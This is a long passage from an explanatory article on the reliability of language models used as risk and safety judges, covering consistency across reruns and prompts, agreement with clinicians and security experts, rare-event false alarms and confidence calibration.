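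Step-by-step reasoning did help GPT-4o in Wen and colleagues' tests, raising its average F1 over four safety benchmarks from 64.4 to 71.2, with gains on all four. GPT-4o wasn't specially trained to apply the safety guidelines, which may explain why it benefited but Na's trained classifiers didn't. The scoring also required GPT-4o to name the right category of harm, so some of the gain may have come from choosing categories more accurately rather than from detecting harm better.

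Wen and colleagues' own classifier, ThinkGuard, gives the label first and then a critique. It averaged 74.8 across four benchmarks, compared with 72.3 for the same base model trained only on labels, though the gain came from two of the four. Since the critique comes too late to affect the label, any benefit must have come from training the model to write critiques. They report that putting the critique after the label worked about as well as training the model to reason first. This order also lets the software stop after the label when nobody needs the critique.

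#### A reason can make the judge look more certain

In the school example, the probability of "high" was 58% before the model wrote anything, and either 90% or 10% once it had written a reason. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that writing an explanation first also narrowed the distribution of scores in models used as judges. They asked four models to score responses from 1 to 9, with or without first writing a brief explanation, and examined the probability each model gave to each score. When GPT-4o explained first, the standard deviation of its distribution fell from 10.3% to 3.9% of the length of the scale.

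The effect on accuracy depended on how the researchers used those probabilities. When they took only the most likely score, dropping the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points on one benchmark, although GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 1.1. When they averaged the scores, weighted by probability, dropping it raised accuracy by 6.5 points. A JSON level is a single choice, so the 1.4-point figure is more relevant to a risk judge. On the benchmark's safety questions, the explanation made the most likely score more accurate for two models and less accurate for the other two.

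The explanation mattered much more when smaller models had to choose the better of two responses. Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained as a judge, got 75.4% right on another benchmark with an explanation and 33.4% without. Choosing between two responses is harder than rating one, and the smaller models seem to have needed the extra reasoning.

Narrower probabilities are harder to use for setting a strict limit on false alarms. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that reasoning improved accuracy in detecting unsafe content and false claims but could reduce recall at such limits. In Na's tests, a reasoning classifier caught 10.1% of harmful cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, while a classifier that only assigned labels caught 44.8%. The two had different designs, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

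### What changes with hidden reasoning

None of these experiments swapped the fields in a model known to use hidden reasoning, so there is no measurement of how field order affects accuracy, agreement with people or the spread of ratings in the models OpenAI's advice is about.

Field order probably matters less for models that reason before answering. The model has considered the case before it writes either field, so the visible reason will often repeat its earlier conclusion. But if the hidden reasoning leaves the model undecided between medium and high, the wording of the visible reason could still affect which level it chooses. Field order also matters more when the model reasons very little, as it may at a low effort setting or on a message that looks easy.

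If the reason comes first, the judge has to write an explanation for every message. At Anthropic's assumed 3% of messages flagged, that means about 33 times as many explanations as its moderation prompt requires, since that prompt asks for them only for flagged messages. For a judge with hidden reasoning, that is a lot of extra text for an unproven benefit. For a judge without it, the order needs to be tested on labelled cases, and the test could also include letting the model reason in prose before the JSON.

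The test also has to confirm that the model wrote the fields in the intended order. With OpenAI's structured output, listing the reason first in the schema is enough, but with Anthropic's the reason must also be a required field. Without an enforced schema, the model may not follow the requested order. The developer should check the order in the raw response, because software that stores the object may rearrange its fields.

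## Does the same case get the same level?

When a developer swaps two fields and some levels change, the swap may not be the cause. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a judge compared two models' answers twice with nothing altered, and 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. The overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points because most of the changes cancelled out. The two models were almost evenly matched, and picking the better of two answers is a different task from rating risk, so a risk judge may be more consistent. But a developer still has to run the old version twice to learn how many levels change without the swap.

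"Consistent" can mean four different things, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another:

| What to compare | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| One judge's levels for the same case, asked twice | Repeatability |
| One judge's levels under two wordings of the prompt | Whether the level depends on phrasing |
| Two judges' levels for the same case | Whether the level depends on the choice of model |
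| A stated reason and the level next to it | Whether a single answer contradicts itself |

### Agreement beyond chance

Percentage agreement flatters a judge when most cases are harmless. Suppose a judge rates the same 100 messages twice, with these invented results:

| | Second run: low | Second run: high |
|---|---|---|
| First run: low | 88 | 5 |
| First run: high | 5 | 2 |

The runs agree on 90 messages. But each run rated 93 messages low and 7 high, and two runs that handed out levels at random in those proportions would agree 0.93² + 0.07² = 87% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement exceeds that expected figure, as a share of the most it could exceed it by:

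```
kappa = (observed agreement - expected agreement) / (1 - expected agreement)
      = (0.90 - 0.8698) / (1 - 0.8698)
      = 0.23
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The low value matters in practice because, if the software blocks every message rated high, a rerun would release five of the seven blocked messages and block five others.

Krippendorff's alpha works in a similar way but starts from disagreement:

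```
alpha = 1 - observed disagreement / expected disagreement
```

For these 100 messages it comes to 0.24. Alpha can compare more than two runs or judges at once, and its ordinal version gives more weight to a disagreement between low and critical than to one between low and medium.

In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) prefers a third coefficient, Gwet's AC1, because kappa can be misleadingly low, or undefined, when runs agree almost all the time. AC1 assumes that raters agree by chance only when they are uncertain. For the 100 messages it gives 0.89, which counts as "almost perfect" on the scale Shergadwala uses. The 88 easy cases account for most of that score. A team looking for rare threats would learn more from the 0.23, and more still from the four counts in the table.

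All these coefficients depend on the cases as well as the judge, so coefficients from different test sets are hard to compare. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example in which a reliability coefficient borrowed from exam statistics was 0.52. A scorer that never made a mistake would have got the same value on the same responses.

### Judges and clinicians on suicide risk

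VERA-MH tests how safely chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, compared its judge with clinicians. They simulated 90 conversations in which one language model played a user and GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro played the chatbot. The ten user profiles ranged from no suicide risk to immediate risk.

The judge rates the chatbot's replies, not the user's risk. It checks whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, directed the user to human help, kept the conversation supportive and respected the limits of an AI. On each of these five points, the replies get one of four ratings: "Best Practice", "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm", "High Potential for Harm" or "Not Relevant". Four models acted as judges, using the same 30-item form as the clinicians, and each judged all the conversations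 five times. Three of the study's six clinicians rated each conversation, and the rating that at least two of them gave became the consensus. These are the alphas:

| Judge | Five runs of the same judge | Judge and clinicians' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The four judges agreed with one another at 0.78, so replacing the judge changed far more ratings than rerunning it. The individual clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77. Agreeing with a consensus is easier than agreeing with one person, but when the researchers treated GPT-4o as one more rater alongside the clinicians, alpha was 0.76. By this measure, GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians about as well as another clinician would have.

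In the 232 cases where GPT-4o and a clinician disagreed, the most common split (19.8%) was GPT-4o choosing "High Potential for Harm" and the clinician choosing "Best Practice". Clinicians also disagreed with one another most often over these two ratings. The rubric makes this likely because one serious fault is enough for the worst rating. Two raters who differ only on whether the chatbot gave a specific 24-hour crisis service can end up at opposite ends of the scale. A risk judge that sets its level by the worst thing it finds will have the same weakness.

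Bentley and colleagues' full counts give less support to the conclusion they draw from this pattern, that the judge errs on the side of caution when it disagrees. Across 1,350 comparisons with individual clinicians, GPT-4o missed a "High Potential for Harm" rating in 61 and gave one that the clinician hadn't in 53. Measured against the consensus, the four judges caught between 77.4% (Sonnet 4.5) and 84.9% (GPT-5.2) of the "High Potential for Harm" ratings, even though Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha. The differences in alpha are within the margin of error, but the results still show that alpha is a poor guide for choosing a judge when missed harm matters most.

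Agreement also depended on which model's replies the judge was rating. GPT-4o's alpha with the consensus was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. The clinicians were also most consistent with one another on GPT-4o's conversations, so favouritism may not explain the gap. Their practice rounds had suggested that longer replies covering many points were harder to rate consistently.

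The results come from simulated conversations. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind VERA-MH, and trained together on the rubric, so clinicians from elsewhere might agree less with one another and with the judge. The researchers also work for the company and hold equity in it.

### Three judges on medical answers

Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, used an output very close to a JSON risk assessment and got much lower agreement. Six small models answered 200 real patient questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 3.5 then rated the 1,200 answers for six kinds of risky language. For each kind, a judge returned whether it was present, a severity from 0 to 5, a rationale and the words that triggered the rating. The severity measured the harm that could follow if the patient acted on the answer, whether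 or not the answer was correct. These are the alphas between the three judges:

| Severity rating | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Doses | 0.71 |
| How urgently to seek care | 0.66 |
| Drugs not to combine | 0.62 |
| Instructions to start, stop or change a treatment | 0.53 |
| Overconfident claims | 0.31 |
| High-alert medication | 0.19 |
| Overall risk | 0.48 |

According to Doshi, judges agree when a category has clear verbal signs, such as a number of milligrams, and disagree when it needs clinical judgement. This is only partly convincing. The prompt names the high-alert drug classes and lists the hedging words that rule out an overconfident claim, so the two categories with the weakest agreement have verbal signs too. With drugs, the difficulty may be the context. A warning that St John's wort interacts with warfarin counts, but a statement that warfarin is a blood thinner doesn't. If few answers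 mentioned such drugs in a way that counted, that rarity would also lower alpha, as it did for the 100 messages.

The judges also used the severity scale differently. For the same 200 answers from the model Mistral-7B, the average severity of overconfident claims was 0.27 with Gemini as judge, 0.75 with Haiku and 1.07 with GPT-4o mini. The prompt describes what severities 1 to 5 mean for this category, but a threshold chosen for one judge would still flag a very different number of answers with another.

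The overall risk level is the highest severity in any category, so one judge's stray rating can determine it. A team that stores each category's rating, rather than only the overall level, could act on the doses rating and send the high-alert medication rating to a pharmacist.

Differences in method could explain part of the gap between 0.48 and 0.78, so the gap doesn't show that judges are worse at medicine than at suicide risk. VERA-MH broke each rating down into specific items and mostly used larger models. Doshi's judges chose from six severity levels instead of four categories. Doshi also had no clinician ratings, so the study can't show which judge was closest to the truth.

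Scores from Claude Haiku 4.5, the model in Anthropic's moderation example, also varied little between runs but differed more from another judge's. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Haiku scored how far other models' answers departed from acceptable behaviour, and 94% of its scores were identical over three runs. Its alpha with a second judge was only 0.627. A developer who replaces a judge should therefore set the thresholds again, even if both models give repeatable scores.

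### Why a rerun changes the level

A judge draws its level from a probability distribution, and the chance that two independent draws match is the sum of the squared probabilities:

```
P(same level twice) = p(low)² + p(medium)² + p(high)²
```

If a judge gives "high" a probability of 0.98 and "medium" 0.02, two runs match 96% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, two runs match 50.5% of the time. Most changes in level between runs should therefore come from cases where two levels are about equally likely.

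Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, checked this with Jev, a classifier-like model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reason. They had it make each of 819 decisions five times, judging whether a student's chemistry answer met a given criterion. The verdict changed at least once for about 3% of the decisions. For all of these, the average probability of "met" was within 0.1 of the 0.5 cut-off.

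Language models used as judges changed their verdicts more often. Rao and Callison-Burch sent each request twice to three models that reason before answering and return a verdict with an explanation. GPT-5.6 Luna changed 13.8% of its verdicts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 12.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 7.4%. The researchers didn't collect probabilities from these models, so it's unknown whether the changed verdicts were also close calls. Many probably were, because hidden reasoning can lead to either verdict in an ambiguous case.

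The number of levels probably matters as well, because each extra level adds a boundary that a case can fall near. In the same reruns, these percentages of verdicts stayed the same:

| Judge | Chemistry criteria, met or unmet | Learners' essays, five levels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.7 | 87.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 95.8 | 82.7 |

Essays are also harder to judge than chemistry facts, so the extra levels may not explain the whole difference. A developer who takes the same action for "high" and "critical" could still merge them, which would remove one boundary without changing how any case is handled.

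Repeatability can be much worse on open-ended tasks. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), three models judged chatbot answers to MT-Bench, a set of questions on writing, reasoning and other subjects. Each model's alpha with itself over three runs was between 0.265 and 0.563. The most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Two of the models repeated their ratings of news summaries well for coherence but very poorly for fluency. If nearly all the summaries were fluent, the lack of variety could have lowered the fluency figure.

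#### Temperature and repeated votes

Developers often try to get the same level each time by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the random draw favors the more probable tokens. At 0, the software takes the most probable token. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, the temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the judge.

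Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee the same level. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, Gemini changed 7.4% of its verdicts at temperature 0, and DeepSeek changed 12.1%. DeepSeek's requests went to several hosting companies, which may have added to its changes. Luna accepts only a temperature of 1, so its users can't set it to 0.

Some inconsistency has little to do with random sampling. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how unstable two Qwen3 models were when they compared pairs of answers. On its harder questions, the smaller model's instability score was 0.379 at both temperature 0.1 and temperature 0.9.

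Temperature 0 can also hide a judge's uncertainty. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.55 to "medium" and 0.45 to "high", it will return "medium" nearly every time, and the moderator won't see how close the message came to being blocked.

Taking a majority vote over several runs helps least with the closest calls. If a judge picks "high" with probability 0.6, the majority of three runs picks it 64.8% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran judges 50 times per question and found that extra votes add little after about 20 runs, which is far too many for a comment filter. It is more practical for a developer to run the judge twice and send disagreements to a person. At a probability of 0.6, two runs disagree 48% of the time, so this catches many of the close calls.

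### Changing the prompt

A judge that passes a rerun test may still answer differently if the developer rewords or rearranges the prompt. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends checking for this before comparing the judge's answers with people's, because a comparison with one prompt may not hold for another.

Rao and Callison-Burch had their judges assess each text one criterion at a time and then, in separate runs, against all the criteria at once. On the texts they used for reruns, the two arrangements agreed less often than two identical runs did. The difference was 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 10.3 for DeepSeek and 3.5 for Gemini. The two sets of runs were eight days apart, so a model update could have contributed to the difference.

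Judging all the criteria together rather than separately raised Luna's accuracy on learners' essays by 5.9 points but lowered it on answers to general questions by 5.3. If a moderation prompt asks for separate levels for hate, threats and self-harm, a developer who splits it into three prompts should expect some levels to change, and can't assume that the new ones are better.

Adding definitions can also change a model's answers, sometimes for the worse. When Rao and Callison-Burch told Jev what "met" and "unmet" meant, the share of chemistry criteria it judged as met fell from 78.4% to 67.9%, closer to the human graders' 59.5%. The same addition lowered the accuracy of a similar model, Perplexity's Decider, by 7.6 points on health chatbots' replies. This may be partly because the definition of "met" referred to something present in the reply, while one criterion was met when something was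 absent, namely inaccuracies that could lead to harm. Jev's accuracy on that criterion fell by 30.8 points with the definitions, though this was based on at most 13 cases.

These tests rearranged a prompt or added to it, so they don't measure how often a paraphrase alone changes the risk level. A developer can measure that by writing three or four versions of the prompt that mean the same thing and running each twice on the same messages. If the risk levels differ no more between versions than between two runs of the same version, the wording isn't causing the differences.

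### Keeping the probabilities

A single level discards information about how close the decision was. Here are two invented messages, with low, medium and high counted as 1, 2 and 3:

| Message | P(low) | P(medium) | P(high) | Most probable level | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 | medium | 2.45 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | medium | 1.65 |

A judge that reports its most probable level rates both messages medium, though it nearly rated A high and nearly rated B low. The expected score keeps them apart by weighting each level by its probability:

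```
expected score = 1 × p(low) + 2 × p(medium) + 3 × p(high)
```

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different probability distributions over scores can produce the same discrete rating but different expected scores. The paper's method, also called TrustJudge, asks the judge to rate on a finer scale, such as 100 points instead of 5. It then averages all the permitted scores, weighted by their probabilities, and converts the result back to the original scale.

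The TrustJudge paper tested whether a judge model's scores contradicted its choices when it compared two answers directly. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the TrustJudge method reduced contradictions from 23.32% of pairs to 14.89%. Some of that reduction follows from the definition of a contradiction, which includes pairs where the judge gives both answers the same score but prefers one of them. TrustJudge averages scores, and averaged scores are much less likely to tie than whole numbers from 1 to 5. The test did not measure whether scores change between runs.

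Copying the method's published formula would flatten the probabilities. The text describes the usual conversion of raw scores into probabilities, but the printed formula applies that conversion to the probabilities themselves. On a scale from 0 to 3, a judge that gave 3 a probability of 1 would get an expected score of 1.95 instead of 3. Dividing each permitted level's probability by the total for all permitted levels avoids this.

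For a risk judge, the probability of "high" may be more useful than the average, because averaging assumes that the step from low to medium is as large as the step from medium to high. A rule that sends a message to a moderator when P(high) exceeds 0.2 would send message A but not message B. A message close to 0.2 could still get a different result on a rerun. Jev's changed verdicts came from this kind of cut-off.

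The JSON object doesn't contain these probabilities, so the developer has to get them from the software that runs the model. They are also less informative when the model reasons first, because they then depend on whichever interpretation it has just written, as in the school example. To account for the other interpretations, the developer would have to average over several runs, including the reasoning.

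### The same level for different reasons

Shergadwala's judges returned JSON objects containing a question, a justification and a yes-or-no answer, in that order. They answered questions such as whether a text had at most 200 words or a constructive tone. The texts were performance reviews and career statements written by a language model. Over repeated runs, four judges gave the same answers more than 99% of the time.

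Their justifications were much less stable. Shergadwala grouped the justifications for each question by the evidence they gave and measured the share of runs in the largest group. That share was above 90% for questions about whether particular items appeared in the text, 35% to 83% for questions about tone and style, and as low as about 19% for questions that required counting.

The 19% sounds worse than it is, because the method treats a count of 155 words and a count of 156 as different reasons, though both support the same answer about a 200-word limit. For questions about tone, it may also treat a paraphrase as a new reason. But a text can have only one word count, so most of the counts must have been wrong, and the same errors would have changed the answer for a text of 199 words. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything it can check. For a risk judge, that would include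 the number of messages a user has sent or whether a link is on a blocklist.

A moderator who investigates a blocked post by running the judge again may therefore see the same level with a different reason. The company needs to store the original reason so that users can appeal against it.

A reason can also contradict the level it accompanies, as sometimes happened when models rated dialogues before explaining the rating. A developer can look for such cases by hiding the level, asking a person which level the reason supports, and comparing that person's answer with the judge's. This check takes only one run of the judge, and it catches contradictions that a rerun would miss because they recur every time.

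### Repeatable and wrong

A judge that gives the same case the same level every time may still be wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch repeated a sample of their requests to Perplexity's Decider a few minutes later and got identical verdicts and probabilities. Yet Decider disagreed with the human label on about a fifth of the chemistry criteria and a quarter of the criteria for health chatbots' replies.

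The judges in *LLM Judges as Raters* had the same problem with essays. Nine of the twelve reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single rating, and the other three needed two. But the best judge agreed with the human scores more closely than two trained raters agreed with each other on only one of the four essay sets. Part of the error was each judge's own tendency to score too harshly or too leniently. Changing the temperature from 0 to 0.7 moved the judges' average harshness by no more than 9 points on a scale of 1,000. Averaging more runs makes a judge's score more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

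Agreement between different judges can mislead in the same way. On all seven of Rao and Callison-Burch's graded test sets, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, where independent errors would have produced about 50%. Some of these may not be plain errors, because the human raters had often disagreed about the same cases. But a developer who adds a second judge to catch the first one's mistakes should expect it to miss many of them.

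## Are the levels right?

Developers may judge whether a level is right by comparing it with what experts would say, what a written policy requires, or what later happened, and these standards can conflict. Suppose an agent deletes a folder of old backups at a user's request. A security engineer might rate the risk high because backups are hard to replace, while the risk is low under the company's policy because the user asked for the deletion. If nobody later needs the backups, the deletion will have done no harm.

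None of the standards is fully reliable. Experts disagree, and a judge can apply a bad policy correctly. Outcomes depend partly on luck, and they are missing for anything the judge blocked, because nobody finds out what a blocked upload would have leaked.

### Eighteen answers from a supplier

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) compared models with people who work in security and IT. They invented a business partner and wrote one question for each of the 18 CIS Controls, a list of recommended security practices from the Center for Internet Security. They also wrote the partner's answers, which were mostly reassuring but included some weaknesses, such as a software inventory that covered only about 85% of the company's programs.

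Fifty people, 64% of them senior or expert, rated the risk in each answer from 0 (low) to 10 (high). Five models did the same, and the researchers averaged five runs of each. The last column shows how closely each model's ratings moved with the people's averages:

| Rater | Average rating | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 2.92 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.87 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.73 | 0.63 |
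| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.69 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.50 | 0.71 |
| Average of the models | 1.94 | 0.81 |
| People | 3.60 | |

The models gave lower ratings than people did, but broadly agreed with them about which answers were worse. The correlation of 0.81 slightly overstates the agreement because it is raised by one answer, the software inventory, which came out riskiest in both the people's average and the average of the five models. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the 18 averages, is about 0.67. People and models differed most on a hardware inventory that covered about 98% of the company's equipment. People rated it joint sixth riskiest, while the models rated it second safest.

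Suppose a company sends every answer rated 3 or more to an analyst. It would send 17 of the 18 answers if it used the people's average ratings, but only 3 if it used the models'. This could happen even if the models ranked the answers perfectly, because their ratings are lower and the cut-off is fixed at 3.

Moving the cut-off can correct a shift of this kind. With a cut-off of 1.15 on the models' average, the company would send the same 17 answers, but it could find that number only by having people rate the same cases. Moving the cut-off wouldn't correct mistakes in the order. If the company sent only answers that people rated 4 or more, the analyst would get those on the software inventory, vulnerability management and suppliers. No cut-off on the models' average picks out only those three, because the models rated staff training as riskier than two of them.

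The models rated the risk lower than the average person did. Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk, but the results can't show this because the partner is fictional and has no true level of risk. People's ratings of the same answer had an average standard deviation of 2.44 points, more than the 1.66-point gap between people and models, so some practitioners probably gave ratings as low as the models'. Senior and expert staff gave an average rating of 3.87 and less senior staff 3.12, and ChatGPT's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the less senior staff.

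### Software flaws and a written standard

Security teams often rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor makes eight judgements, such as whether an attacker needs an account and whether confidential data leaks. A formula turns these judgements into a score from 0 to 10, which determines the level.

Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, gave eight models 240 reports from Huntr, a platform that pays researchers for finding flaws. The researcher and the software's vendor had already agreed on a rating for each report. The best combination of model and prompt matched the agreed level 49.58% of the time, compared with 39.17% for always answering "Medium".

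Most of the models' errors were overestimates, the opposite of the CIS result. Every combination of model and prompt overestimated at least 45% of the scores. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity reports as low. Feng and colleagues point out that a high rating needs only one plausible route to serious harm, while a low rating requires ruling such routes out, and reports rarely contain enough information to do that.

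The models also rated harm that might follow as if it had been shown. One flaw let an attacker overwrite files. Its agreed rating for confidentiality was "None" because the flaw disclosed no data, but every model that gave a usable answer rated it "High". One model's stated reason was that an attacker who could overwrite files could then run code and read data.

The source of the text may help explain why the two studies found opposite errors. A company describing its own security has reason to sound safe, while the researchers who write bug reports usually earn more for severe flaws. If a model's ratings partly follow the tone of the text, they would be too low for company descriptions and too high for bug reports. Neither study tested this, but a developer could write the same facts in a calm and an alarming tone and compare the levels.

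Most of the eight models are old, and Feng and colleagues tried a current one, Claude Opus 5.5, on only four reports. One report described a website that let users change their email address without entering a password. Opus inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the reporter hadn't claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. Huntr scored it 8.1, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 3.5. The two published ratings disagreed on three of the four reports, so some of the apparent errors on the 240 reports may be defensible ratings.

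When a policy has a formula, ordinary code can apply it. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), a model without special training wrote the CVSS judgements, a score and a severity label. The label matched the model's own score only 37.0% of the time. Calculating the severity from the judgements instead raised severity accuracy from 20.8% to 43.5%, although the scores calculated this way were further from the truth than the model's own. Training on the task raised severity accuracy to 69.6%.

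### Medical triage, with experts and with outcomes

Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*, tested 12 models on how urgently a patient needs care. The four levels run from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Some of the correct levels came from earlier datasets, and a panel of 20 emergency physicians supplied the rest, with five rating each case. On 527 clear cases, the models chose the correct level between 53.3% and 85.3% of the time. These are the results for four of them, in per cent:

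| Model | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3 | 18.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.0 | 5.5 | 16.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.0 | 28.8 | 8.2 |

Gemini and GPT-5-mini were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5-mini set the risk level too low for more than six times as many patients. A clinic worried about missed emergencies would prefer Gemini, but one with a crowded waiting room might not.

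Linzmayer and colleagues could not assign a single correct level to about a third of the cases the physicians rated (217 of 667), because the physicians disagreed too widely. Agreement on those cases was barely above chance (alpha = 0.041), as expected for cases selected for disagreement. A developer who assigns a single label to cases like these will count reasonable answers as errors.

Overall accuracy can also hide failures on the most serious cases. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that OpenAI's consumer health tool rated 52% of emergencies too low. The tool recognised strokes, but told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

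Hospital records let researchers check ratings against what later happened to patients. Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, used notes from 228,104 visits to two children's hospitals. GPT-5-mini read the notes on two children at a time and chose the more urgent case. It agreed with the clinicians' triage levels on 73% of pairs. The model correctly identified which child the hospital later admitted 85% of the time, compared with 91% for the clinicians' levels. The model did at least as well as the clinicians at identifying which child would spend longer in intensive care or die within 30 days.

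A model can therefore disagree with experts fairly often and still be as good as they are at spotting the worst cases. The comparison somewhat favours the model, though, because doctors wrote the notes after triage and may have known more by then. The test on deaths used only 217 pairs. The model also tended to rank younger children as more urgent. It was right 89% of the time when an infant was more urgent than an adolescent, but only 52% of the time when the adolescent was more urgent. Because it only ranked pairs, the study can't show whether the model's levels would fall on the right side of a threshold.

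### When danger is rare

Even a judge with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms. In this invented example, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. The judge flags 90% of the dangerous actions and 1% of the harmless ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

Only 9 of about 109 flags are correct, or roughly 8%. Catching all ten dangerous actions would raise that share only to about 9%, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. OpenAI reports recall for Auto-review's safety tests, but recall doesn't measure the share of flags that are correct.

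Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged actions. A person who reviews them has to check only 109 actions instead of 10,000, and still finds nine of the ten dangerous ones. If the software blocks every flagged action, it stops about 11 harmless ones for each dangerous one.

Many published tests use about as many harmful cases as harmless ones, which makes flags look far more reliable. With 5,000 dangerous actions and 5,000 harmless ones, the same judge's flags would be right 99% of the time. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) uses a balanced test built from seven safety benchmarks. GPT-5.4 mini flagged 80.6% of the harmful items and 9.7% of the harmless ones. At those rates, about 8% of the model's flags would be correct on a website where 1% of posts were harmful. The real share might be higher, because some of the harmless test items were written to look suspicious.

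### Does the confidence match the error rate?

A judge can report its confidence in a JSON field, or the developer can read the probability it gave to the label's token. Either number is calibrated if it matches how often the judge is right. Of all the answers given with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. Researchers usually sort answers into groups by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

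```
ECE = sum over groups of
      (share of answers in the group)
      × |accuracy in the group - average confidence in the group|
```

If a judge said 95% every time and was right 80% of the time, its ECE would be 0.15.

Hu asked six open models for a JSON verdict and a confidence from 1 to 10, and all six were overconfident. For the five in the main ranking, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probability ranged from 0.127 to 0.368, and the stated confidence was better calibrated for every model. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a similar result for a judge comparing pairs of answers. The judge's stated probabilities were off by 0.12 on average and its token probabilities by 0.27.

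That advantage may depend on how researchers measure the token probability. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed and measured the answer's token probability after different prompts. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt reversed whether the token probability or the stated confidence had the lower ECE. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better when measured after the prompt that had produced the answer. These were factual questions, but a developer who uses token probabilities should likewise take them from the judge's actual response.

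When models state their confidence, they keep repeating a few numbers, which limits where a user can set a cutoff. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values across a whole set of film reviews, and gave exactly 95% more than half the time. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate, but reaching 98% meant setting aside 39.7%, because the model gave no values in between. Weighting each digit of the stated number by its token probability reduced the share that had to be set aside for 98% accuracy to 28.1%.

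A well-calibrated judge can still be bad at detecting danger. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of Hu's five ranked models but missed 54% of the harmful items. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model always states its overall accuracy as its confidence. Its ECE is zero, but nobody can use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

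According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard is among the strongest safety classifiers but makes more errors at over 90% confidence than a better-calibrated one. Sending only low-confidence cases to a person would miss those errors.

Overconfidence is fairly easy to reduce. Hu used temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every probability by one number, T, chosen to fit labelled cases:

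```
new log-odds = log(p / (1 - p)) / T
```

With T = 3, a probability of 0.98 becomes 0.79. On cases not used for the fitting, this cut the models' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It changed no verdicts, because 0.5 stays at 0.5 and the cases keep their order.

A correction fitted on balanced cases still gives the wrong probabilities where danger is rare. If half the test cases are dangerous, a calibrated 90% means odds of 9 to 1. In traffic where one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

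### Setting a threshold on labelled cases

With a probability that is calibrated for real traffic, the threshold follows from the costs. Flagging is worthwhile when:

```
p × cost of a miss > (1 - p) × cost of a false alarm
```

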